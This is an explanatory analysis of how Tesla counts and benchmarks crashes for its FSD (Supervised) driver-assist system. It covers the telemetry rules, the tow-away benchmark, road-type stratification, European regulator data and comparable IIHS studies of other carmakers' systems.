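Tesla's robotaxis have driven a few million miles, but its customers drive billions of miles a year with FSD (Supervised). Tesla counts their crashes using telemetry, the data each car sends to the company. This method has an advantage over most records of human driving because it doesn't depend on anyone calling the police.

### What Tesla counts

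A collision is major if an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as an explosive seat-belt tensioner, fires in the Tesla. Less severe collisions are minor. In its European dossier, Tesla describes low-severity collisions as "near-deploy" events, in which the computer that controls the restraints registers an impact but doesn't fire them. Many scrapes would be too gentle to register, so they wouldn't count as minor collisions.

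Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at impact or at any point in the five seconds before it. Tesla says it includes those five seconds because drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take over. It also counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Koopman (2025), an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this good practice in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, but approves of little else in the method.

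This process does not record whether anyone was hurt, so Tesla's figures do not give an injury rate. Tesla says in Hawkins's article for The Verge, *Tesla is getting better about reporting FSD crash data*, that drivers report injuries voluntarily and inconsistently, and that health privacy laws put other records out of reach. Koopman replies that Tesla already has to report injuries and deaths to NHTSA, could count the lawsuits it receives, and could sample claims from its own insurance business. Tesla has a point, because those sources would not produce a complete injury rate, but they would produce a minimum number of deaths, which Tesla doesn't publish either.

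Tesla nevertheless estimates that the system could prevent over 32,000 deaths and 1.9 million injuries every year. Some of the researchers who spoke to Reuters called those figures meaningless because Tesla assumes that an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and is at least seven times safer than each one.

Restraint deployment is also a poor measure of harm to people outside the car. In explaining why it did not use the federal fatality database as its benchmark, Tesla notes that some crashes in it deploy no restraints or are hard to detect, depending on what the car hits. Tesla doesn't give examples, but pedestrians and cyclists are the obvious ones, so a Tesla on FSD could kill someone on foot without adding to the company's count of major collisions.

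### From Autopilot reports to "nine times fewer"

Tesla began posting quarterly crash statistics in October 2018, according to Collision Repair Mag. The reports mainly covered Autopilot, an older and simpler system for highways, and combined its data with FSD's. Nedelea (2025) reported in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* that by October 2025 the results had worsened for three quarters in a row, and the claimed advantage over human drivers had fallen from ten times to nine.

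In November 2025 Tesla published a separate report for FSD. It listed 715 major collisions in over 3.6 billion North American miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims*. That is one per 5,109,476 miles, compared with one per 698,781 miles for the average US vehicle, so vehicles using FSD went about seven times as far between major collisions. Excluding Autopilot lowered the claimed ratio, because nearly all Autopilot miles were on highways, where crashes are rarer.

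Tesla updated the figures in February 2026, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the underlying counts. The last column below converts those counts to the usual rate.

| Driving | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | 0.19 |
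| Manual Tesla with active safety features | Over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 0.46 |
| Manual Tesla without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 1.17 |
| Average US vehicle | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 1.52 |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and warnings for drowsy drivers. The Teslas without them are mostly early Model S and Model X cars built before Tesla offered such features, not new cars with the features switched off.

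Between November and February, FSD's miles per major collision rose from 7.3 to 8.0 times the average for US vehicles. About three-fifths of that increase came from the US average, which fell from 699,000 miles per major collision to 660,000. FSD's figure improved by only 4%, which is well within the range of chance. The 95% interval for a count of 830 major collisions is about 775 to 889, or 5.0 to 5.7 million miles per major collision.

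Later updates give similar figures. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) still gives 5.3 million miles per major collision for FSD. By late July the figure was 5.5 million, compared with an unchanged 2.2 million for manual driving with active safety features, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. FSD cars had a minor collision every 1.6 million miles, and manually driven ones had one every 717,000. Tesla's 2025 Impact Report, summarised in IT之家's *特斯拉2025报告* (2026), puts FSD's major-collision rate at an eighth of the US average and its minor-collision rate at a seventh. By November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions. If the benchmark was still 660,000 miles, a rate of one major collision per 5.6 million miles or so would be enough to round up to nine.

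Motorhead argues that FSD's record worsened in 2026. The blog counts 950 federal reports of Tesla driver-assist crashes with an airbag deployment from January to September, about 2.7 times as many as in the same months of 2025. But owners also drove far more with FSD. They drove 4.25 billion miles with it in 2025, according to Teslarati (2026), and about 29 million miles a day by late April 2026, a pace of over 10 billion a year. Higher mileage could explain most, perhaps all, of the increase in crashes.

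Motorhead's more useful finding is that a growing share of FSD driving is in cities. Non-highway roads accounted for 36% of FSD miles in the November 2025 report and 42% in the October 2026 one. Tesla's benchmarks imply that cars have roughly three times as many major collisions per mile on those roads. At that ratio, the shift would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7% even if the system drove just as well as before. A flat overall rate in 2026 could therefore hide a small improvement on each kind of road.

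### How Tesla builds the US average

No federal database counts vehicles whose restraints fired and divides them by miles, so Tesla makes an estimate from two sources. The miles come from the Federal Highway Administration's annual total for all vehicles. The crashes come from the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), in which NHTSA samples police-reported crashes where a tow truck took away at least one passenger vehicle. Tesla then calculates

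US average = miles driven by all vehicles ÷ vehicles involved in tow-away crashes.

With the February figures, 3.3 trillion miles divided by 5 million vehicles gives 660,000 miles.

Tesla rejected two other federal databases. It excluded the broader national sample of police-reported crashes because most of them only damage property, and the fatality database because it covers only the worst outcomes. Tesla argues that tow-away crashes come closest in severity to its own major collisions and are counted whether or not anyone was injured.

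Parts of this method put Tesla at a disadvantage. The mileage total includes heavy trucks and motorcycles, but the CISS sample excludes crashes that involve only those vehicles, so the average vehicle looks a little safer than it is. Waymo's injury benchmark adjusts for underreporting, but Tesla's benchmark doesn't, although some tow-away crashes must be missing from police records.

#### Splitting the average by road

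The federal sources don't divide crashes and miles into highway and non-highway driving in the way Tesla does, so Tesla borrows the split from its own manually driven cars:

US highway rate = US overall rate × (manual Teslas' highway rate ÷ manual Teslas' overall rate).

It does the same for other roads. According to Koopman, in November 2025 this gave one major collision per 1.5 million highway miles and one per 505,000 non-highway miles. These figures imply that manually driven Teslas had major collisions at about 47% of their overall rate on highways and about 138% of it on other roads.

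Tesla defends the borrowing by noting that this fleet has more than three million US cars, spread across every state and driving over 30 billion miles a year. But a fleet that large isn't necessarily typical. If pickup trucks or old saloons have a different balance of highway and city crashes than Teslas do, both road benchmarks are wrong, and data from more Tesla miles won't correct them.

Koopman also objects that the definition of a highway is unclear. Tesla's US report refers to map data, the number of lanes and controlled access. Interstates are among the safest American roads and rural state highways among the most dangerous, so how Tesla classifies rural state highways matters a great deal. The European dossier is clearer, defining highways as limited-access roads that normally exclude pedestrians and cyclists. If Tesla applies the same rule in its US report, rural two-lane roads count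 as non-highway. Koopman also argues that Tesla's split conflicts with NHTSA's figures for rural and urban deaths. This argument is weaker because it compares airbag crashes with deaths, and because a rural road is often not a highway in Tesla's sense.

Tesla's headline claim of seven times fewer collisions on all roads is better than its figure for either highways or other roads. On highways, FSD cars went 8.9 million miles per major collision in the November report, 5.9 times the US average for those roads. Off highways, Tesla claimed five times fewer collisions. The combined figure can be higher than both because FSD drivers do a larger share of their driving on highways than the benchmark assumes. Weighting the US average to match FSD's mix of roads would put the overall advantage between five and six times, rather than seven, using Tesla's own numbers.

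#### The benchmark for minor collisions

Tesla calculates its US average for minor collisions from its average for major ones, not from a count of crashes. It multiplies the major-collision rate by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas, which is about three to one. In November 2025 this gave one minor collision per 229,000 miles, the figure Electrek later used to judge Tesla's robotaxis. The claim of seven times fewer minor collisions therefore doesn't independently support the claim about major ones, and any error in the tow-away estimate affects both.

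### Why tow-aways are not airbag crashes

A bent wheel or a leaking radiator can make a car need towing even if no airbag deployed. The benchmark is even broader because Tesla counts every vehicle in a tow-away crash, including those that were driven away.

As a made-up example, suppose 100 crashes each involve two cars, and that 130 of the 200 cars are towed and airbags deploy in 65. Tesla's benchmark for human drivers would count all 200 cars, while the rule Tesla applies to its own fleet would count about 65. The benchmark would therefore make the human crash rate look about three times as high as it should.

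In Waymo's benchmark for city streets in the areas it serves, human-driven vehicles have 1.06 crashes that fire their own airbags per million miles. Tesla's average is 1.52 per million, even though it includes highways, where crashes are much rarer. That would be surprisingly high if it counted only crashes violent enough to fire restraints.

In May 2026 Reuters published an analysis by Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician. The federal data that Tesla used also identify crashes in which airbags deployed, so Benedetti counted only those crashes for both Tesla and the average driver. Tesla had claimed, for Autopilot and FSD combined, that its cars travelled ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Benedetti found that they travelled about three times as far, which lowers the reduction in the crash rate from 90% to 67%. Two other traffic-safety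 researchers checked the calculation and agreed with it.

Tesla says that it kept its processing of the federal data to a minimum to avoid bias. That doesn't explain this choice very well, because selecting the crashes in which an airbag deployed alters the data less than splitting a national average by road type using ratios from one company's cars.

Benedetti's correction doesn't fix the method's other flaws, so he doesn't conclude that FSD is three times safer than the average driver. The Tesla miles in that comparison are disproportionately highway miles, the cars are much newer than average, and drivers choose when to switch the systems on. A human also supervises throughout.

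His result also isn't an estimate for FSD alone. Dividing the later FSD-only figures by the same factor of three gives a rough advantage of 2.4 times for November 2025 and 2.7 times for February 2026. Matching the mix of roads as well would lower the November figure to between 1.7 and 2 times.

### New Teslas and old cars

The average Tesla in the United States is 4.1 years old, and the average vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility data cited by Reuters. Most carmakers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring in recent years, so a new car of almost any make should crash less often than the average car on the road. Ten of the researchers Reuters consulted said the age gap skews Tesla's comparison.

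Tesla acknowledges the difference in age but says the US average only reinforces its comparison between Teslas on FSD and Teslas that people drive manually, which it calls "the most direct and statistically valid" one. It also offers its oldest cars as a stand-in for the ageing national fleet.

Those groups make it possible to break the February claim into steps.

| Step | Miles per major collision | Gain |
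|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle to an old Tesla without active safety features | 660,000 to 855,000 | 1.3 times |
| Old Tesla to a newer one with active safety features, driven manually | 855,000 to 2.2 million | 2.5 times |
| Newer Tesla driven manually to a Tesla on FSD | 2.2 million to 5.3 million | 2.4 times |
| All three steps | 660,000 to 5.3 million | 8.0 times |

The eightfold figure is the product of three gains, and only the last involves FSD. By Tesla's figures, a Tesla owner who never uses FSD already does 3.3 times better than the average driver. The last gain, 2.4 times, overstates FSD's effect because it doesn't adjust for where and when people use the system. On highways alone, Koopman puts the gap at 1.8 times (8.9 million miles against 5 million), and he doesn't trust that figure either.

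The middle step reflects more than safety features, because early Model S and newer Model Y cars also differ in construction and probably in who owns them. The group of old cars is also small, and its 250 collisions give an interval of roughly 760,000 to 970,000 miles per collision.

The first step also has an implausible consequence. If the US average is about 2 million miles per airbag crash, as a threefold correction implies, then old Teslas have major collisions 2.3 times as often as other vehicles of about the same age. Tesla's count includes restraints other than airbags, so an airbag-only benchmark may be somewhat too strict, and police records may miss some airbag crashes. Either would mean that the fair correction is smaller than threefold. Koopman noticed a mismatch in the opposite direction in Tesla's uncorrected figures for non-highway roads. Tesla's oldest cars go 776,000 miles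 per major collision and the average US vehicle goes 505,000, so they don't look like good stand-ins for each other.

### Crashes that the count can miss

#### The five-second window

If a driver switches FSD off seven seconds before impact, Tesla doesn't count the crash as an FSD crash, although NHTSA's 30-second rule would require a report if the crash were serious enough. Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, and Senator Markey's office adds that dangerous behaviour by the system may be why a driver takes over.

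NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot shows that hazards often develop slowly enough for the length of the window to matter. Investigators had enough data on 109 crashes to work out when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the driver could have seen it five seconds or more before impact, and in 19 of those 59, more than ten seconds before. But these figures don't show how many crashes the shorter window removes, because a crash in which the driver never took over counts under either rule.

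If a window longer than five seconds added 100 major collisions to the 830 in the February figures, FSD's rate would rise by 12%, to one per 4.7 million miles, and its claimed advantage over the US average would fall from 8.0 times to 7.2. The five-second window would have to miss about 1,200 crashes, more than the 830 it counted, for FSD's rate to match that of manually driven newer Teslas. The five-second rule therefore probably makes FSD look safer than it is, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Tesla could resolve the question by publishing the count for both windows.

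#### Cars that can't transmit

Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that it may not learn of a crash if mobile coverage is poor or the car's communication equipment is damaged. Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because the car was so badly damaged. The senators rely on his article for this point in their letter.

Missing crash reports probably have little effect on the rate of major collisions. If 5% of FSD's major collisions never reached Tesla, the true number in February would have been 874 instead of 830, and the advantage over the US average would be 7.6 times. Manually driven Teslas use the same equipment, so missing reports should affect both groups about equally unless severe crashes are more common in one of them. They would distort a count of deaths much more, because the crashes most likely to destroy the transmitter are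 also the most likely to kill.

Tesla's records have also been wrong about whether a car sent a crash report. In the Benavides case, a lawsuit over a severe Autopilot crash, Tesla said it did not have a report that the car had in fact sent, according to Koopman. An outside auditor would therefore need to check how Tesla handles the data it receives, as well as which cars fail to send any.

### What outsiders can check

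Tesla publishes totals rather than a list of crashes, so outsiders can't check its 830 major collisions one by one against the federal reports, as they can with Waymo's crashes. Tesla's redactions in the federal database also make matching harder. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published peer-reviewed studies of Autopilot, told Hawkins that he is "forced to trust Tesla here" because nobody has independently verified the data. He has also said that he struggles to publish studies of Tesla's numbers because reviewers assume the numbers are fake.

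The federal reports allow one crude check of Tesla's count. Motorhead's percentages imply about 350 Tesla driver-assist crashes with an airbag deployment in the first nine months of 2025. The federal total should be larger than Tesla's, because NHTSA's rules also include crashes on Autopilot, airbag deployments in any vehicle, and crashes in which the system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. Yet Tesla counted 830 major collisions for FSD alone over the 12 months covered by its February update.

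If anything, that is evidence that Tesla's safety page doesn't leave crashes out. Tesla's count also includes Canadian crashes, as well as crashes in which only a seat-belt tensioner fired, which may not qualify for a federal report. These could explain much of the difference. Tesla's federal reports for 2025 could also be incomplete, a possibility NHTSA was already investigating. Without a list of the 830 crashes, an outsider can't tell how much each of these contributes.

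Tesla also tracks the number of miles between driver interventions, which would reveal more about the software itself. Two large screens displayed this figure in the Utah office where staff label FSD video. A former employee told Reuters that it went up and down "like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. The measure is imperfect, because drivers take over for trivial reasons as well as dangerous ones, but it would give some idea of how often they prevent a crash, which a crash rate leaves out.

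In a June 2026 letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever tested Tesla's claims for statistical soundness or requested the data and definitions behind them. They also asked what the agency had concluded about the five-second window and the missing telemetry. Most of the senators' criticisms come from Reuters and Koopman, and the senators go further than the evidence in suggesting that Tesla may have chosen the tow-away benchmark to mislead. Their questions to NHTSA are still reasonable. When Reuters asked the agency similar questions in May, NHTSA referred the news agency to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and had brought no enforcement action against Tesla.

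### General Motors and Ford

General Motors makes a bolder claim than Tesla but gives much less detail. According to Koopman, it reports no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise, from about 200,000 users. He points out that at-fault crashes are not the same as all crashes. The claim doesn't include the total number of crashes, so it can't be used to calculate a crash rate or be compared with Tesla's figures, which include crashes that other drivers caused.

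At the rate of major collisions Tesla reports for FSD on highways, the 700 million miles would have produced about 79. Other drivers would have caused some, but they would be very unlikely to have caused all of them. A true count of zero would put the rate of at-fault crashes below one per 190 million miles, at 95% confidence. That result depends on who decides fault and what "at-fault" refers to. The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for supervising it, so a company could blame a driver for failing to brake and describe the system as faultless.

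At the time of the fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford could not have calculated a crash rate for BlueCruise from vehicle telemetry, as Tesla does for its own system, because Ford's programmes for evaluating BlueCruise did not transmit crash data.

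## Crash rates with driver assistance on and off

Comparing Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD) with Teslas that people drive themselves is a better test of FSD than comparing them with a national average, which includes cars of every make and age. Nearly all the cars in both groups have modern safety equipment, and Tesla records their crashes in the same way, so the comparison doesn't mix crashes counted by tow-aways with crashes counted by airbag deployments. Koopman, who rejects most of Tesla's statistics, agrees that manually driven Teslas are the right baseline for deciding whether switching FSD on makes a car safer.

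In comparisons of crash rates with driver assistance on and off, drivers rather than researchers decide when the system is on. They usually switch it on where they expect it to work well, and they take over when it struggles. Both habits can make the system look safer than it is.

### How the choice of road can look like safety

Suppose a driver-assist system has no effect on crashes. Whether it is on or off, cars have 0.2 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.8 on other roads. Drivers cover 100 million miles with the system on, mostly on highways, and 100 million with it off.

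| | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 90 million | 30 million |
| Highway collisions | 18 | 6 |
| Highway rate per million miles | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Miles on other roads | 10 million | 70 million |
| Collisions on other roads | 8 | 56 |
| Rate on other roads per million miles | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Overall rate per million miles | 0.26 | 0.62 |

The overall rate is 58% lower with the system on, although the system has not prevented a single collision.

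Analysts can remove the error by stratifying by road type, which means comparing highway driving only with highway driving and other roads only with other roads. In this example, they would find no difference on either type of road. To get a single figure, they can apply both sets of rates to the same mix of roads. If half the miles were on highways, both groups would have 0.5 collisions per million miles.

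This corrects only for differences between road categories. If "other roads" includes both quiet side streets and dangerous junctions, and drivers use the system mainly on the side streets, the same error remains within that category.

### Goodall's correction of the Autopilot figures

In January 2017, NHTSA reported that the rate of airbag crashes in Teslas had dropped by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the steering component of Autopilot. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* analyzed the underlying data, which its authors had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, and concluded that the finding was not well founded because of problems with the mileage figures for the time of installation.

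The best-known correction for road type is by Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*. He used Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021, in which the crash rate on Autopilot was on average 43% lower than in manual driving with active safety features. Tesla didn't publish the mix of roads, so Goodall estimated it from two other studies:

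- Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recorded 323,384 miles of driving in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more accounted for 93% of the Autopilot miles and 30% of the manual ones.
- A national study had recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. They had 386 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, or 2.01 times as many.

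Goodall assumed that the ratio of 2.01 also held for Teslas. If h is a car's crash rate on freeways, its overall rate is then

overall rate = h × (freeway share + 2.01 × share on other roads).

In early 2021, Autopilot's rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. Freeways accounted for 93% of those miles, and the estimated rate on them was 22.3. Goodall then applied the national study's mix of roads, 28% freeway and 72% other, which raised Autopilot's overall rate to 38.6. Manual driving already had almost that mix, so its rate rose only from 48.8 to 49.5.

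| Average of 11 quarters | Autopilot, crashes per 100 million miles | Manual with active safety features | Autopilot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla reported | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% |
| Adjusted for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% |
| Adjusted for road type and driver age | About 11% higher | About 11% higher | Still about 10% |

The age adjustment matters for comparisons with the general public. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and drivers under 25 crash more than twice as often as average. Goodall had no separate ages for Autopilot users, so he raised the crash rates with and without Autopilot by the same proportion, which left the ratio between them unchanged.

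The remaining 10% is a rough estimate. In individual quarters, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate ranged from 32% below the manual rate to 9% above it. The average also depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01 between crash rates off and on freeways. If that ratio were above about 2.3, Autopilot's advantage would disappear. Tesla's 2025 data for manual driving put the ratio for major collisions at 3.5, though with a stricter definition of a highway than Goodall's 55 mph rule. At 3.5, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate would have been about a third higher than the manual rate.

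Tesla has since replaced the figures that Goodall adjusted. His later paper, *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), describes how the company reviewed its old reports in January 2022 and sorted the crashes into those with and without Autopilot. His 10% therefore applies to an older system, as Tesla first reported it. The method is still useful, and Tesla now publishes enough about road types for FSD that the adjustment no longer requires data from Boston drivers.

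### Tesla's fleet collision study

The most detailed comparison of crash rates with driver assistance on and off is in the dossier that Tesla prepared for European regulators. It covers North American driving from January to October 2025 and divides roads into four classes, including arterials, which carry through traffic, urban collectors, which serve towns and downtowns, and local access roads, which lead to particular addresses.

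Tesla reports each result as an incidence rate ratio, which is the crash rate on FSD divided by the rate in manual driving. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.55 means the rate is 45% lower on FSD. These are the results for major collisions, compared with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

| Road class | FSD collisions | FSD miles (millions) | Manual collisions | Manual miles (millions) | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
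|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 2,430 | 11,409 | 0.55 | 0.46 to 0.66 |
| Arterial | 29 | 201 | 1,153 | 2,511 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.45 |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 | 6,275 | 8,258 | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.59 |
| Local access | 49 | 82 | 2,810 | 2,812 | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.79 |

The reductions range from 40% on local roads to 69% on arterials. Minor collisions were 48% to 59% less frequent. Every interval is well below 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Tesla also checked whether daily crash counts varied more than a Poisson process would predict. They did for manual driving on highways, so Tesla used a negative binomial model for those counts to allow for the extra variation.

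Across all the roads in the table, FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, a rate 61% below that of manual driving. Manual drivers covering the same mix of roads would have had about 753 collisions over that distance, which makes FSD's reduction 49%. Road type therefore explains part of the raw gap, but the remaining difference is far larger than the one Goodall found for Autopilot.

Changes over time offer some further support. On urban collector roads, FSD's major-collision rate fell 43% from 2024 to 2025, while the manual rate barely changed. Tesla had released a major new version of the software at the end of 2024. On highways, FSD's rate rose 17%, but the 2024 figure is based on only 29 collisions, and the change could easily be due to chance.

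The FSD figures cover only vehicles with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer, while the manual group appears to include Teslas of any age that have active safety features. Some of FSD's advantage may therefore come from its cars being newer. Tesla could remove this doubt by publishing the manual rate for Hardware 4 cars alone.

### Easy miles and hard moments

Tesla acknowledges in the dossier that sorting by road type does not remove other differences, including traffic, weather, time of day and hard situations such as unprotected turns and construction zones. Although its advertising makes a much stronger claim, Tesla describes the results in the dossier as "observational associations under stratified exposure conditions" and warns against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

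Koopman gives an example of how this could favour FSD. Drivers report that it switches off in sun glare, which also blinds people, so some of the most dangerous miles count as manual driving. He also points out that drivers who use FSD may differ from those who don't. Tesla's 6.4 billion FSD miles, spread over about 2.9 million equipped US cars, average only about 2,200 miles per car, so much of the driving must come from a minority of owners. These owners may be more careful than the rest or live in places with better roads.

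Tesla's own figures show that such differences can be large. In 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million highway miles in Europe and 0.213 in North America. Both groups were similar cars on the same class of road with FSD off, but the European rate was 45% lower, a gap equal to FSD's advantage on North American highways.

Differences in driving conditions would have to be extreme to explain all of FSD's advantage. Suppose that hard conditions make a major collision ten times as likely per mile, and that they account for 15% of manual miles but only 2% of FSD miles on the same kind of road. A system that did nothing for safety would then appear to halve the crash rate. If hard conditions were only five times as dangerous and made up 20% of manual miles and 5% of FSD miles, the same system would appear to cut the rate by a third. Nobody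 outside Tesla knows which example is closer to actual driving conditions.

#### When the driver takes over

Driver takeovers distort the comparison in two ways. A driver who takes over in time prevents a crash that the software was about to cause. If the driver takes over more than five seconds before a crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Counting it this way lowers FSD's rate but hardly raises the manual rate, because the manual group is much larger.

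Tesla's European route tests are a rare source of data on how often drivers step in. Trained safety drivers made 611 runs on difficult routes through Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla scored how FSD handled each junction, crossing or traffic light, and recorded a failure if the driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or legal. FSD passed about 99% of roughly 233,000 tests.

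Yet judging by the route lengths and number of runs, the tests covered only about 14,000 miles, so the 2,267 failures average about one every six miles. Traffic lights account for 846 of them. Tesla deliberately chose hard routes, one intervention may have counted as more than one failure, and the company classifies none of the failures as safety-critical. Even so, FSD's record of millions of miles between major collisions depends on people correcting it far more often than that.

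Takeovers may also help explain the most striking result in the dossier. During seven weeks in late 2025, Tesla counted eight minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes on FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, which makes the FSD rate 99% lower. The cars are better matched here, because both groups had Hardware 4 and owners who had enabled FSD, but the lane changes may differ. FSD can wait for a wide gap, while a driver about to miss an exit may take over and force their way in. Tesla doesn't explain how it classifies a lane change that FSD begins and the driver finishes.

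### The first European customers

Until 2026, Tesla's European evidence came from its own test drivers, who covered about a million miles on FSD with no collisions "due to FSD performance". Manually driven Teslas in Europe would be expected to have only about one collision of any severity over that distance. Counting only collisions caused by FSD is also a looser test than Tesla's usual rule, which counts collisions regardless of fault.

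Customers began using FSD in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, and in Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium over the next two months. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives Tesla's counts up to 24 August. The baseline is again manually driven Teslas with active safety features in the same countries.

| | FSD collisions | FSD distance (million km) | Manual collisions | Manual distance (million km) |
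|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 3 | 65.5 | 137 | 578.1 |
| Other roads | 9 | 36.6 | 490 | 717.6 |
| All roads | 12 | 102.1 | 627 | 1,295.7 |

Tesla's headline figure from these data is 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving. That figure combines all roads, but 64% of the FSD distance was on highways, compared with 45% of the manual distance. At the manual collision rates for each type of road, drivers would have had about 40 collisions over FSD's distance and mix of roads. FSD had 12, which is 3.4 times fewer. With so few collisions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 6.5.

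Such small counts can change quickly. *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU* (Thai, 2026) reports totals from an earlier release, in which FSD had no highway collisions and six on other roads up to 26 July. Tesla claimed a highway advantage of 8.5 times, although no ratio can be calculated from zero collisions. Manual drivers would have had about 8.6 collisions over the same distance, so Tesla seems to have treated zero as one. Over the next four weeks, FSD had six more collisions, three of them on highways, and Tesla's headline figure fell from 5.2 to 4.1. For those four weeks alone, the advantage was 2.9 times.

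#### What the regulators made of it

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has examined the evidence more closely than any other outside body. According to Tesla, RDW took part in a months-long audit that checked the North American collisions for duplicates and confirmed whether FSD was on. The audit resolves some of the doubts about whether Tesla counts crashes correctly, but FSD miles may still have been driven in easier conditions, because a crash count can't show the weather on miles without a crash.

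Alvarez reports that RDW also reviewed the first 24 million km of Dutch customer driving and found no "relevant incidents". Manually driven Teslas would have had about 12 collisions over that distance at the rate in Tesla's European data. The finding is encouraging, but how encouraging depends largely on what RDW considers relevant.

France rejected FSD in its current form in July 2026, citing a tendency to exceed speed limits, and Sweden and Finland raised concerns. Tesla's dossier includes an analysis of 708 samples of European driving above the detected speed limit, in which FSD almost always kept to or below the median speed of the traffic around it. The analysis doesn't address whether FSD obeys the law. EU countries scheduled a vote for 6 October on extending the approval to the whole bloc.

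### Nissan and BMW: cars with and without the system

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compare cars that have partial automation, their term for Level 2 systems, with otherwise similar cars that don't. They count every crash, whether or not the system was on, so a crash in an equipped car still counts towards that group's total if the driver took over just before it.

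*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), the main study, covers Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and BMW's Driving Assistant Plus both combine adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with lane centring, which steers continuously. Cicchino used police-reported crashes from 17 states, estimated mileage from odometer readings, and adjusted for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and sex.

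#### Why lane centring has to be separated from emergency braking

Cars with partial automation almost always have automatic emergency braking too, which is known to prevent crashes. Emergency braking is always on and acts only when a crash is imminent, while the driver has to switch on the lane centring that partial automation provides. If researchers compared cars that have both systems with cars that have neither, they would credit partial automation with preventing crashes that emergency braking had prevented.

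On highways, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and emergency braking ran into the car ahead 62% less often than Rogues with neither. Crediting ProPILOT Assist with that whole reduction would overstate its effect, because emergency braking alone cut those crashes by 49%. Rogues with both systems had 26% fewer of these crashes than Rogues with only emergency braking.

The table gives rate ratios comparing cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the relevant crash-avoidance feature. That feature was emergency braking for rear-end crashes and, for lane departures, a system that steers a drifting car back into its lane.

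| Crash type | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

Something about these cars or their owners other than ProPILOT Assist must be lowering the crash rate, because the reductions are at least as large on slow roads as on highways. Drivers seldom use the system on slow roads, where its lane centring works only behind another vehicle, and it can't prevent crashes while it is off. The reduction of about a quarter in the highway column therefore may not be the share of crashes that the system prevents.

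Better headlights may explain part of the difference in lane-departure crashes. That difference was widest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages (IIHS, 2024). Headlights wouldn't explain the difference in rear-end crashes, but buyers who pay extra for the system may also drive more carefully. Cicchino could not separate mileage by road type, so differences in where the two groups drove could also have affected the results.

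She left out BMW's rear-end crashes because the cars with partial automation also had a better version of emergency braking. That difference complicates HLDI's earlier studies of the same vehicles. HLDI used claims for damage to other people's property, per year of insurance, and found these reductions:

| Equipment | Nissan | BMW and Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 8% | 13% |
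| Those plus adaptive cruise control | No further benefit | 25% |
| Those plus lane centring | No further benefit | No further benefit |

Adaptive cruise control could explain BMW's jump from 13% to 25%, but so could the better brakes. HLDI found no additional benefit from lane centring for either maker. However, its data don't include road type, and many claims are for low-speed collisions, which would hide a modest benefit on highways.

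General Motors' Super Cruise produced a similar result. In 2022, Leslie and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared GM cars with and without it, looking only at rear-end and lane-departure crashes on highways. They reported no meaningful difference in risk, according to Cicchino.

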